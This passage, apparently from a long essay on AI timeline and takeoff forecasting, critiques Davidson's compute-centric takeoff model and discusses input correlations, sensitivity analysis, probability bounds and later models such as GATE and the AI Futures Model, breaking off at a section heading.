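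Widening the gap also makes the easiest tasks easier, because the steps below 20% are the same size as those above it. One critic showed this by raising the training requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and the gap from 1e4 to 1e7. These changes leave the requirement for 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, so they represent the case where a forecaster learns only that the hardest tasks are harder than expected. The table shows how the other requirements change under Davidson's curve and under the critic's alternative.

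| Share of tasks | Both curves, gap of 4 OOMs | Davidson's curve, gap of 7 | Critic's curve, gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 | 5e36 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3e30 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 4e30 | 3e29 | 4e30 |

The wake-up, when investors recognise AI's potential, happens once AI can automate 6% of tasks. Under Davidson's curve, the compute needed to reach that point falls about tenfold, from 5e30 to 5e29 FLOP, and the wake-up happens about two and a half years earlier. A more pessimistic estimate for the hardest tasks therefore makes the investment boom start sooner.

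The wake-up can come earlier even when every level of automation above 20% requires more compute. The critic started from forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's preferred inputs, then raised the training requirement from 3e29 to 1e33 and the gap from 100 to 100,000. These changes roughly tripled the compute AI needs to perform 20% of tasks but cut the compute it needs for 6% by about two-thirds, so the wake-up came earlier.

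The critic's curve bases the compute requirements for the easy tasks on the 20% requirement alone. AI can perform 10% of tasks with about 14% of that compute, and 5% with about 4%. The requirement for half of all tasks is a weighted average, with about 0.5% of the weight on the AGI requirement and the rest on the 20% requirement. These weights reproduce Davidson's curve at his best-guess inputs, so the two curves differ only when the inputs change.

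With the gap at 7 orders of magnitude, the alternative does not move the wake-up but lengthens takeoff from about 8.6 years to 11. AI has to cross 4.7 orders of magnitude, instead of 3, before it can perform half of all tasks, so automation helps with less of the gap.

The curves also imply different timelines if an algorithmic breakthrough makes AGI easier to reach. Suppose AI needs 1e32 FLOP for 20% of tasks, and an algorithmic trick then suffices for the rest, so there is almost no gap. Under Davidson's curve, the wake-up moves three years later and AGI comes only a little over a year earlier. Under the critic's curve, the wake-up doesn't move and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff takes less than a year under both.

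Davidson commented on the critique before its publication. It credits him with defending his rule on the grounds that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, one should expect them, other things being equal, to be more bunched together below it. The *Takeoff speeds report* also notes that the results are not sensitive to small variations in the curve, but a tenfold change in the compute needed for the wake-up is not small.

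The critic also found that the code doesn't match Davidson's own view. Davidson expected that going from about 1% of tasks to 20% would take at least roughly as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%. With his best-guess inputs, the code gives about 1.9 OOMs for the first range and 4 for the second.

Which curve is better depends on why the gap is wide. If tasks vary more in difficulty than forecasters thought, the whole curve should stretch, as Davidson's does. If only a few of the hardest tasks need very long training horizons, the lower end of the curve should not move. A single number for the gap can't distinguish these cases, so the model needs a separate input for the easy tasks.

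### Does a slower takeoff bring AGI forward?

Davidson concludes that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. This holds in the model because weaker systems arrive sooner and help build AGI. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* also offers its conclusions to people who reject that framework.

The critic replies that this conclusion also requires the causes of slow takeoff to be independent of the causes of late AGI. If firms find it unexpectedly hard to fit AI into their work once it can do 20% of tasks, that is a reason to widen the gap. The same difficulty may also make it harder for AI to compensate for tasks that only people can do, which lowers the bottleneck parameter ρ. It could also make firms unwilling to pay for models that think for a long time, so developers couldn't use extra thinking to make up for a smaller training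 run.

The critic left the model's training requirement alone but widened the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, lowered ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and switched off the option of thinking longer. With all three changes, takeoff became slower and AGI came later. With half of research tasks automated, the change in ρ alone lowers the ceiling on research output from 8 times the level without AI to about 3.5 times.

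A similar objection applies to Davidson's second conclusion, that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. AI might automate the easy tasks and then stall for lack of good data on the others, and disappointed investors might cut their spending. Takeoff would then be slow even with a modest training requirement. The simulation can't produce this outcome because it doesn't model data or disappointed investors cutting their spending.

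The pattern reverses when the requirement is not held fixed. Even in Davidson's own results, raising the median requirement from 1e31 to 1e36 FLOP both delays AGI and slows takeoff. Someone who doesn't know the requirement but learns that takeoff will be slow should therefore usually expect AGI later.

New kinds of work create a dependence that is harder to handle. Davidson suggests including any tasks that AI can't yet do in the training requirement. But the longer AGI takes, the more new tasks the economy may create, so this input would depend on the date the model is supposed to forecast.

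### Drawing the shared causes

A directed graph makes such links visible. The forecaster writes down each quantity and draws an arrow from one to another if the first helps determine the second. A small graph for takeoff has these arrows:

- scaling exponents → training requirement, effective FLOP gap, estimated algorithmic progress
- horizon length → training requirement, effective FLOP gap
- training requirement, effective FLOP gap → compute needed for 20% of tasks
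- algorithmic progress, compute needed for 20% of tasks, effective FLOP gap → takeoff time

The arrows from the scaling exponents mostly show how an error in one estimate spreads to others. If an exponent is wrong, the estimate of how much data a brain-sized model needs will be wrong, and so will the training requirement. The estimate of how many OOMs a given improvement in ability takes will also be wrong, which makes the gap wrong. Past progress will be divided incorrectly between compute and algorithms too, as in the earlier example where the two errors cancelled.

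The graph should have an arrow from horizon length to the gap only if hard tasks need longer horizons than easy ones. If every task needed horizons a thousand times longer, the training requirement would rise by three orders of magnitude and the gap wouldn't change. A forecaster has to decide which of these to believe in order to draw the graph, but not to label the correlation "medium".

The same approach helps with the compute needed to run AI. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a model that takes ten times as much compute to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train, because a larger model also needs more data. Model size therefore needs arrows to both training compute and running compute. Horizon length needs an arrow only to training compute, because a longer horizon doesn't raise the compute needed to run the model.

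Inputs with no shared cause can also become dependent once someone observes a quantity they jointly determine. For example, the training requirement and the gap together determine how much compute AI needs to perform 20% of tasks. Since current AI can't readily perform 20% of tasks, a low requirement implies a narrow gap.

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes two feedback loops in software research. Better software raises the effective compute of the largest training run, so AI automates more tasks, and it also lets developers run more AI researchers on the tasks already automated. Both increase research, which improves software further. A graph whose arrows run in a circle doesn't show what to calculate first, so the forecaster has to draw each year's software and research separately, with software in 2030 affecting research in 2030, which affects software in 2031.

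### From a graph to numbers

The most direct way to quantify an arrow is with a conditional distribution, which gives the probabilities for one input at each value of another. Suppose AGI is equally likely to need short-horizon or long-horizon training. With short-horizon training, the median requirement is 1e31 FLOP and the median gap is 3 OOMs. Long-horizon training raises both medians by 5 OOMs. Within each case, let the requirement and the gap vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 OOMs and 1 OOM. When the two cases are combined, the correlation between the requirement and the gap is about 0.6. This correlation comes entirely from uncertainty about the horizon, so it would disappear if the horizon were known.

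The disadvantage is that the number of judgements can grow exponentially with the number of inputs (Clemen and Reilly, 1999, *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*). If four inputs each have three possible levels, a fifth that depends on all of them needs 81 separate distributions, one for each combination of levels. Analysts avoid this by looking for dependencies they can leave out.

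Clemen and Reilly propose a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. For two inputs with cumulative distributions F1 and F2, a theorem that Sklar proved in 1959 guarantees that some copula K gives

F(x, y) = K(F1(x), F2(y))

The forecaster can therefore choose the distribution of each input first and add the dependence afterwards. The normal copula does this using correlated normal distributions. A computer draws two correlated values, say 1.28 and 0.25, which lie at the 90th and 60th percentiles of a standard normal distribution. It then takes the 90th percentile of the training requirement and the 60th percentile of the gap. With Davidson's sampling rule and limits of 1 and 8 OOMs, that gap is 4.8 OOMs. For five inputs, the forecaster needs to choose only ten correlations, one for each pair.

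Correlations between inputs are usually rank correlations, which compare the order of the values instead of their sizes. Epoch's code sets rank correlations between groups of inputs. The Iman–Conover method, which Henke evaluates, imposes correlations on existing draws. It reorders the values of each input until their ranks have roughly the desired correlation. Since only the order changes, each input's distribution stays the same.

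Someone still has to supply the correlations. Clemen and Reilly suggest asking an expert to imagine learning the value of one quantity and then estimate the percentile of the other. If a forecaster who learned that the training requirement was at its 90th percentile would expect the gap to be at its 70th, the rank correlation is (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.5. They also consider asking how often, out of two separate cases, the one with the higher value of one quantity would also have the higher value of the other, but warn that this works less well for one-time events. The arrival of AGI is a one-time event, so the percentile question is the better choice here.

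Clemen and Reilly's method can't represent a U-shaped relationship, such as investment growing fastest when the training requirement is either very low or very high. A normal copula also can't enforce a strict limit, so even with a strong correlation, some draws will pair a low requirement with an impossibly wide gap.

The forecaster can avoid those impossible pairs by drawing the distance from today's largest training run to 20% of tasks, and then the gap from there to AGI, instead of drawing the training requirement directly. Starting from 3e24 FLOP, a distance of 7.5 OOMs and a gap of 4 OOMs give a requirement of about 1e36 FLOP. As long as both numbers are positive, no draw implies that AI could already perform 20% of tasks.

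The new inputs also require an assumption about dependence. If the distance and the gap are independent and equally uncertain, the training requirement has a correlation of 0.7 with the gap, so evidence for a wide gap is also evidence that AGI is hard to train. The forecaster must also find a way to include the biological anchors, which are evidence about the total training requirement, not about the distance or the gap separately.

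### Counting the same evidence twice

Another approach is to draw all the inputs at random and keep only the combinations that fit the evidence about AI today. Davidson does this, but when a combination doesn't fit, he redraws every input except the training requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted that for the same evidence.

Suppose the training requirement is equally likely to be 1e28 or 1e36 FLOP, and the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 6 orders of magnitude. A requirement of 1e28 with a gap of 6 would mean that 1e22 FLOP was enough for 20% of tasks. GPT-3 used more than that and could not do 20% of tasks, so the forecaster has to rule out that pair. The probabilities of the other three pairs then depend on whether the forecaster redraws the requirement, the gap or both.

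| Requirement and gap | Redraw only the gap | Redraw only the requirement | Redraw both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28, 2 OOMs | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 1e36, 2 OOMs | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 1e36, 6 OOMs | 25% | 50% | 33% |

Redrawing both is correct if nobody has used the observation before. But suppose the probability of a 1e28 requirement was originally two-thirds, and someone had already cut it to one-half because AI can't yet perform 20% of tasks. Applying the observation once to the original probabilities gives 50%, 25% and 25%, as Davidson's method does. Redrawing both would cut the probability of the 1e28 requirement again, to one-third.

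Davidson's method is therefore right if Cotra's adjustment already included everything the observation implies about the requirement. It probably didn't, because she left requirements above 1e27 FLOP unchanged. Davidson's tenfold increase for AGI moves that boundary to 1e28 FLOP. A requirement of 1e29 FLOP still conflicts with any gap wider than about 4.5 OOMs. If the requirement and the gap are drawn independently, and the gap is limited to between 1 and 8 OOMs, this conflict rules out more than 40% of the gaps he considered. That is evidence against a requirement of 1e29 FLOP, and neither Cotra nor Davidson used it. Davidson's correlation between requirement and gap makes such conflicts rarer but doesn't remove them.

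A forecaster could avoid both mistakes by starting from Cotra's unadjusted distribution and conditioning the requirement and the gap jointly, and only once, on everything known about current AI.

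## Ranking the inputs and bounding the result

Once a forecaster has chosen the input distributions and how the inputs depend on each other, the simulation produces a spread of takeoff times. Knowing which inputs cause most of that spread shows where better evidence would help.

### Changing one input at a time

Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value, held the others fixed and recorded how much the results changed. He concluded that these inputs matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

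1. the training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty λ
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier research is to automate than other work
6. how tightly the remaining human tasks hold back research, which ρ sets
7. how far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run

Epoch AI calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". Its main advantage is needing only two model runs per input. An input's rank also depends on how wide a range the forecaster gives it. The training requirement ranks at the top partly because it is uncertain by many orders of magnitude (OOMs), and it would rank lower if better evidence narrowed that range, even with the same model equations.

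The method also misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the earlier formula with accelerating growth, widening the gap from 4 to 8 OOMs adds eight years to takeoff if the acceleration rate is zero, but only one year if it is 0.6. The gap could therefore rank very high or quite low depending on which acceleration rate the forecaster fixed.

An interaction between inputs can make an important one look irrelevant. In Tadepalli's model of automated research, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns for efficiency and for the ceiling are both high enough. If a forecaster's best guess puts both below their thresholds, raising either one alone never produces lasting acceleration. Varying one input at a time would therefore make both look irrelevant to that outcome, although raising both above their thresholds would produce it.

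Some combinations are also impossible. For example, Davidson's simulation would reject a training requirement of 1e28 FLOP with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

He avoids this problem in a separate comparison of timelines by changing the two inputs together. AI could automate nearly all cognitive work in 2038 if the requirement is 1e33 FLOP and the gap is 3 OOMs, or in 2050 if the requirement is 1e39 FLOP and the gap is 6 OOMs. Under Cotra's method, which has no feedback from partial automation, the same change in the requirement moves the date of transformative AI by 19 years instead of 12. The effect of the training requirement on the date therefore depends on the forecaster's assumptions about the gap and automation.

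### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis lets all the inputs vary at once. For an output Y and an input X, the first-order Sobol index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | X] is the average output at a given value of X, taken over all the other uncertain inputs. To estimate the index for the gap, a forecaster could sort thousands of simulation runs by gap, split them into narrow groups and average the takeoff time in each. If the averages differ a lot between groups, the gap matters. The index is approximately the variance of these averages divided by the variance of takeoff time across all the runs. It is also the share of the variance in takeoff time that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true gap.

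In the earlier two-input example, with log standard deviations of 0.3 for the gap and 0.2 for the speed, the variance of log takeoff time is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 if the two are independent. The gap accounts for 69% of that variance and the speed for 31%. Knowing the gap exactly would shrink the 90% range from a factor of 3.9 either way to a factor of 2.1, while knowing the speed exactly would shrink it only to 3.1.

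If the output is the number of years instead of its logarithm, the gap alone accounts for 62% of the variance and the speed alone for 24%. The remaining 15% or so comes from their interaction, because a wide gap adds more years when growth is slow.

Interaction between the inputs matters most for extreme outcomes. If the median takeoff is three years and the forecaster only wants to know whether takeoff will last less than a year, the gap alone explains about 40% of the variance in that outcome and the speed alone about 13%. Nearly half comes from their interaction, since a takeoff that short usually requires both a narrow gap and fast growth. A forecaster mainly worried about very fast takeoffs should therefore rank the inputs by their effect on that outcome.

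Some forecasts report enough to estimate one of these indices, although Davidson's published ranking does not use them. For example, Tadepalli's results for the slowest and fastest fifths of efficiency growth imply that efficiency growth alone explains at least 30% of the variance in whether progress keeps accelerating.

### When the inputs are correlated

If the inputs are independent, the variance can be split in only one way into the effects of single inputs and their interactions. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that this split, called the Hoeffding decomposition, is no longer unique when the inputs are correlated. A forecaster who learns the gap then also learns something about the speed, and could credit that shared information to either input.

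Suppose the gap and the speed have a correlation of −0.8. Learning the gap first removes 94% of the variance in log takeoff time and leaves 6% for the speed, while learning the speed first removes 86% and leaves 14% for the gap. These first-order indices, 94% and 86%, add up to 180%, so they can't be shares of the total variance.

Shapley effects average over the possible orders. They are based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. The statistician Art Owen proposed using it to measure the importance of inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives exact formulas for two normally distributed inputs. Applied to the example, these formulas give the following shares, with the gap's share before the slash and the speed's share after it.

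| Correlation | Learn the gap first | Learn the speed first | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 94% / 6% | 14% / 86% | 54% / 46% |
| −0.25 | 77% / 23% | 53% / 47% | 65% / 35% |
| 0 | 69% / 31% | 69% / 31% | 69% / 31% |
| +0.8 | 58% / 42% | 95% / 5% | 76% / 24% |

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 100%. They average over every order in which someone could learn the inputs, and Davidson's top seven inputs have 5,040 possible orders. To reduce the computation, Iooss and Prieur describe sampling the orders at random and replacing a slow model with a fast approximation. On a standard test function, an approximation built from 200 runs was accurate enough, but the estimated effects quickly got worse as the approximation became less accurate.

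An input can have a large Shapley effect even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose takeoff time depended only on the gap, but the training requirement had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap. The requirement would get 0.6² / 2, or 18%, of the variance. It would get this share because learning the requirement would improve the estimate of the gap, but the share doesn't show that changing the requirement would alter takeoff. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) adds that the effects can't distinguish dependence from interaction.

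Shapley effects are most useful for finding inputs to ignore. If an input's effect is close to zero, the input matters neither through interactions nor through correlations, so the forecaster can fix it at a single value. The first-order index is still the better guide to which input to study first, because it gives the share of variance that learning the input's value would remove.

### Bounds that assume no particular dependence

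Every figure in the table above requires someone to choose a correlation. A forecaster who can't defend one can instead calculate what must be true under any dependence. If two events have probabilities p and q, the Fréchet bounds on the probability that both happen are

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the gap is narrow and a 50% chance that growth is fast. The probability of both is 15% if they are independent, 30% if a narrow gap always comes with fast growth, and zero if it never does.

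The same reasoning applies to arguments with many steps. If a forecast requires five things to happen, each with a probability of 90%, and they are independent, the probability that all five happen is 59%. Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

In the two-input example, the standard deviation of log takeoff time ranges from 0.1 at a correlation of +1 to 0.5 at −1, so the 90% factor is between about 1.5 and 6.6. With a median of three years, the narrowest 90% range is about 2 to 4.4 years and the widest is about 0.5 to 20 years.

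These limits assume that the two logarithms are jointly normal, so that a single correlation describes their whole relationship. Other kinds of dependence allow more extreme results. A takeoff shorter than a year requires a gap below 1.74 OOMs or a speed above 1.74 OOMs a year. If the median gap is 3 OOMs and the median speed is 1 OOM a year, the first has a probability of 21% and the second 12%, so the chance of such a takeoff is at most 33%, however the gap and speed are related. The chance is 9% if they are independent, and at most 17% if their logarithms are jointly normal.

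A contrived dependence can reach the 33% bound. It pairs the narrowest gaps with moderately fast growth and somewhat wider gaps with the fastest growth, so that as many pairs as possible finish in just under a year. Nobody has a reason to expect that pattern, so the bound would be a poor estimate of the probability, though it is useful for catching overconfidence.

### Probability boxes

The bounds above assume that each input's distribution is known. Forecasters often know less, perhaps only a minimum, a median and a maximum. A probability box, or p-box, represents this partial knowledge with a lower and an upper curve, which give the smallest and largest probability that the input is at or below each value. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (Troffaes and Destercke, 2011) points out that p-boxes arise naturally when experts give only bounds on percentiles.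 Risk analysts have used p-boxes for decades. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews ways to combine them when the dependence between inputs is only partly known.

Davidson's slides give 1, 3.5 and 8 OOMs for the gap, and 0.5, 1.3 and 2 OOMs a year for the speed. Suppose the outer values are firm limits, the middle values are medians and nothing else is known. The probability that the gap is below 2 OOMs could then be anything from 0 to 50%.

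A takeoff longer than seven years requires both a gap above 3.5 OOMs and a speed below 1.3. Its probability is therefore at most 25% if the two inputs are independent, and at most 50% if their dependence is unknown. A takeoff shorter than a year requires a gap below 2 OOMs, so its probability is also at most 50%. Assuming independence doesn't lower that figure, because the distributions are so uncertain.

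Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, carries p-boxes through models too complicated for this kind of reasoning:

1. Divide each input's probability scale into slices, and find the range of values that each slice allows.
2. Find the lowest and highest output for every combination of slices.
3. Assign probabilities to the combinations. If the dependence is unknown, search all the assignments that fit the individual inputs for those that give the most extreme results.

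Iskandar's example is a decision about how many imported animals to test for a disease. With precise distributions, the median loss is about 1.4 million. With p-boxes for two of the inputs, it could be from 0.3 to 2.9 million, even if all the inputs are independent. Leaving the dependence between two pairs of inputs unspecified raises the upper limit only to 3.1 million, and raises the maximum probability of a loss above 3 million from about 48% to 53%. The imprecise distributions matter much more than dependence in this example, although Iskandar emphasises the effect of dependence.

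The computation this method needs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs with five slices each give about 95 trillion combinations. Davidson's top seven would give only 78,125, though each would require a search for the lowest and highest takeoff time within it. His simulation instead uses precise distributions and one chosen set of correlations, so its percentiles don't show how much the result depends on those choices.

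P-boxes can also help rank inputs, a problem that Ferson and Tucker (2006) examine in *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers*. A forecaster can replace one input's box with a precise distribution and see how much the box for takeoff time narrows. Better evidence would be most useful for the inputs whose replacement narrows it most.

### Karnofsky's case for bounding timelines

Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* applies a less formal kind of bounding to Cotra's forecast. He contrasts her method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Her method leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so he doesn't think it can identify the most likely year for transformative AI.

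He also doubts that anyone will build transformative AI the way the calculation assumes, by training one huge model through blind trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to become useful first and to attract money, attention and data. Researchers would then use these to build broader systems, until some combination of them could automate enough of science to transform the world.

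Karnofsky still thinks that the compute estimates limit which forecasts are reasonable. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing for a brain-sized model. They would also have had 40 years to improve algorithms and collect data, so it would be at least mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived. By 2100, developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

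For each year, he gives his own probability that transformative AI will have arrived and the range of probabilities he could sympathise with.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

These ranges are in effect a very wide p-box for the arrival date. The median date is 2036 at the upper end of the ranges and after 2100 at the lower end. The ranges exclude near-certainty in either direction but allow almost any central estimate.

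They are also Karnofsky's judgements, not calculations from the model. He would normally translate "mildly surprised" into 60–65%, but lowered it to 50% for 2060 because he thinks such a striking claim carries a burden of proof. He set his upper limit for 2036 partly because he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm within 15 years. Someone who did expect one could go above 50% without disputing any of the compute estimates.

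### Existing training runs as a floor

If a certain amount of compute were enough for AGI, developers who had already used that much should have built it. The largest training run in 2023 used about 1e25 FLOP and did not produce AGI, which suggests a floor for the training requirement. Since that requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, the forecaster has to adjust the floor for three years of algorithmic progress. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year, the 2023 run was equivalent to 2.7e26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If they became 10x more efficient each year, it was equivalent to 1e28. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore moves the floor by a factor of 37.

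The floor also assumes that developers had enough time to learn to use the compute. Davidson's definition gives experts about two to five years to experiment before the training run. Failure in the first run of a given size is therefore only weak evidence that the compute was insufficient.

The floor applies only to known methods. By Carlsmith's best guess, a human brain has performed about 1e24 FLOP by adulthood, less than the largest training run of 2023. Some of that brain's ability comes from evolution, but failed training runs still can't rule out a much more efficient algorithm.

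Davidson uses a similar floor when he rejects inputs that imply AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy. He cites estimates of the AI market at $10–100 billion, while automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. But those market estimates reflect only what firms were buying. If adoption was slow, firms might have been able to readily automate more than their purchases suggest, and the filter would reject some inputs that it should keep.

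### Evolution's compute as a ceiling

Cotra estimates that evolution used about 1e41 FLOP to produce human intelligence, so a developer with that much compute might be able to repeat the process. Both Cotra and Davidson assign some probability to higher requirements, so neither treats this figure as a strict maximum.

One reason for doubt is that the estimate counts only the computation in nervous systems. Animals also learned from their bodies and surroundings, which a developer would have to simulate or replace with other data.

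Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. People could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they can infer little from this one success about how often evolution succeeds. If only one such evolutionary history in a thousand led to human-level intelligence, a developer would need about 1e44 FLOP on average to repeat it.

Even a reliable upper bound on the compute required would limit the date only if compute kept growing. If the largest training run of 2023 counts as 2.7e26 FLOP, evolution's total was 14.6 OOMs larger. Developers would reach that total in 29 years if effective compute grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, and in 73 years if it grew by 0.2. Reaching it by 2100 would require average growth of at least 0.19 OOMs a year, or about 55%, for 77 years.

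## How much the choice of model changes the forecast

Since Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, several groups have built models that use different equations, start from different evidence or leave out different factors.

### Spending as a decision

In GATE, a planner decides how much to spend on AI, whereas Davidson set the growth rates of spending himself. Epoch AI concedes that the planner's early investments can differ a lot from what companies actually spend.

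GATE limits how fast the planner can expand by adding a surcharge that rises with the speed of expansion. Under the default formula, adding chips equal to 25% of the existing stock per year costs about twice as much as it would without the surcharge, and adding 100% per year costs ten times as much.

By default, the planner in GATE is certain that AI will eventually automate every task. The model can also include investors who doubt this. In Epoch AI's example, investors give a 50% chance that AI never gets past half of all tasks, 30% that it stops at four-fifths, and 20% that it automates everything. Their doubts reduce investment and slow growth. But AI in the model always reaches the highest share that investors thought possible, so the results never include a future in which automation stalls at four-fifths.

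GATE takes its default training requirement, about 3e36 FLOP, from Cotra. Her figure assumes 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts software progress only from 2025, apparently without adjusting for the five-year gap. Five years of progress would cut the requirement about 14-fold at GATE's rate of 70% a year, or about 240-fold if efficiency tripled each year.

GATE handles the effective FLOP gap better than the Full Takeoff Model. It sets the gap at 55% of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to full automation, which makes the gap about 5.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Because the gap is a fraction of that distance, no setting can imply that AI could already do 20% of tasks, so GATE doesn't need a filter like Davidson's.

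With its median inputs, GATE reaches AGI in 2034. Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional forecasts rather than its own view, and considers the model more useful for studying general patterns than for its numbers.

### Modelling software alone

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model is much narrower. It covers only the feedback from software research after AI can do that research, and leaves out growth in the supply of chips. In the model, whether progress speeds up depends mainly on the returns to research. They estimated those returns from how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen, then raised the estimate because research also makes AI more capable at the same compute. The model can help estimate how fast takeoff ends, but it doesn't give a date for when AI takes over research.

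### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. It replaces the comparison with brains with an extrapolated time horizon and has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder, AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think this takes, then extrapolate the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it.
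2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is the judgement needed to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI improves until it reaches superintelligence, which the model defines as being twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

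In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute. This effort raises software efficiency S according to the growth equation from economics, in which β sets how much harder ideas become to find.

Suppose AI does all the research, while coding labour and compute stay fixed. Only better taste can then increase research effort. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of S, effort grows as S^m and the percentage growth rate of S changes as S^(m−β). Progress accelerates if

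m > β

Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. At the model's median values (m = 0.248, β = 0.315), each doubling takes about 20% longer, so better taste alone does not produce an acceleration. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings get shorter.

In the earlier takeoff model that the same forecasters published with *AI 2027*, research accelerated much faster, with each doubling of research speed taking about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about 10 months at a ratio of 0.7 and about 6.5 years at a ratio of 1.2. The new model's takeoffs are faster than the 6.5-year figure suggests because its supply of compute also grows.

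There is little direct evidence on research taste. The forecasters estimated how quickly AI's taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. They also asked people how much researchers differ in taste, but got only 12 responses.

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030. His own forecast in December 2025 was later and wider, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. According to the AI Futures Project, one reason for the long right tail is that compute and research staff in the model grow more slowly in later years, so a given amount of progress takes longer.

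### What changed since *AI 2027*

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030, while the published model's median was December 2028.

titotal objected to more than the fixed inputs in that model. The curve with 10% shorter doublings gives meaningless complex numbers after it reaches infinity. He found the arguments for this shape weak, and thought one of them pointed the other way. The forecasters had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as a reason to expect accelerating growth. But suppose the delay shrinks from seven months to one between two models released two years apart. Developers then took 30 months to make that progress, not 24, so the release dates make progress look faster than it was.

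Lifland agreed to remove that argument and make several other changes, though he still disagreed with titotal about method. Kokotajlo defends a curve that reaches infinity by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. That is a reasonable argument for expecting the time horizon to rise sharply at some point, but it doesn't support any particular date or the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Kokotajlo accepts that the rise could also come as a sudden jump.

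The AI Futures Model moved the median for full coding automation back by about three to five years. With median inputs, the version of the *AI 2027* model that extrapolates accelerating time horizons gives a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model gives December 2031. The forecasters divide the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay (years) |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 |
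| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | 1 |
| Software research also needs compute for experiments | 1 |
| New input estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 |

New data on time horizons accounts for only about 0.6 years of this shift. The largest correction came from an assumption the forecasters hadn't noticed they were making. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate gradually falls back. If the returns to research are 1, software ends up at most twice as efficient as it would have been without the extra effort, which is a lead of less than eight months when efficiency triples every year.

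The old model also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research, and a bug in the code caused about half of that error. A sensitivity analysis of the old model's inputs would not have revealed the bug or the missing diminishing returns.

### An input that moves the date by two decades

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa writes that changing one input to the new model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

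A simplified calculation shows why the choice of model matters so much. Suppose the time horizon is now one hour and the next doubling will take 5.5 months, the forecasters' median in December 2025. Reaching a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings, and reaching 125 working years, roughly Lifland's median requirement at the time, takes 18. The table gives the total time in years.

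| Each doubling compared with the last | Horizon of 1 year | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 5% shorter | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| The same | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 5% longer | 6.5 | 12.9 |

The required horizon matters much more when doublings don't get easier. Raising it from 1 to 125 years adds nine months in the top row and more than six years in the bottom row. In the full model, the slow cases take even longer because compute growth slows.

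With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, switching from shrinking to constant doubling times moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Using a doubling time of about four months, in line with the recent trend, brought it back to 2030. Past data are little help in choosing between these assumptions, because it isn't clear what a time horizon of several years means. An AI with that horizon might need as much feedback from a manager as a person on the same project would, or much less.

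### Kwa's simpler model

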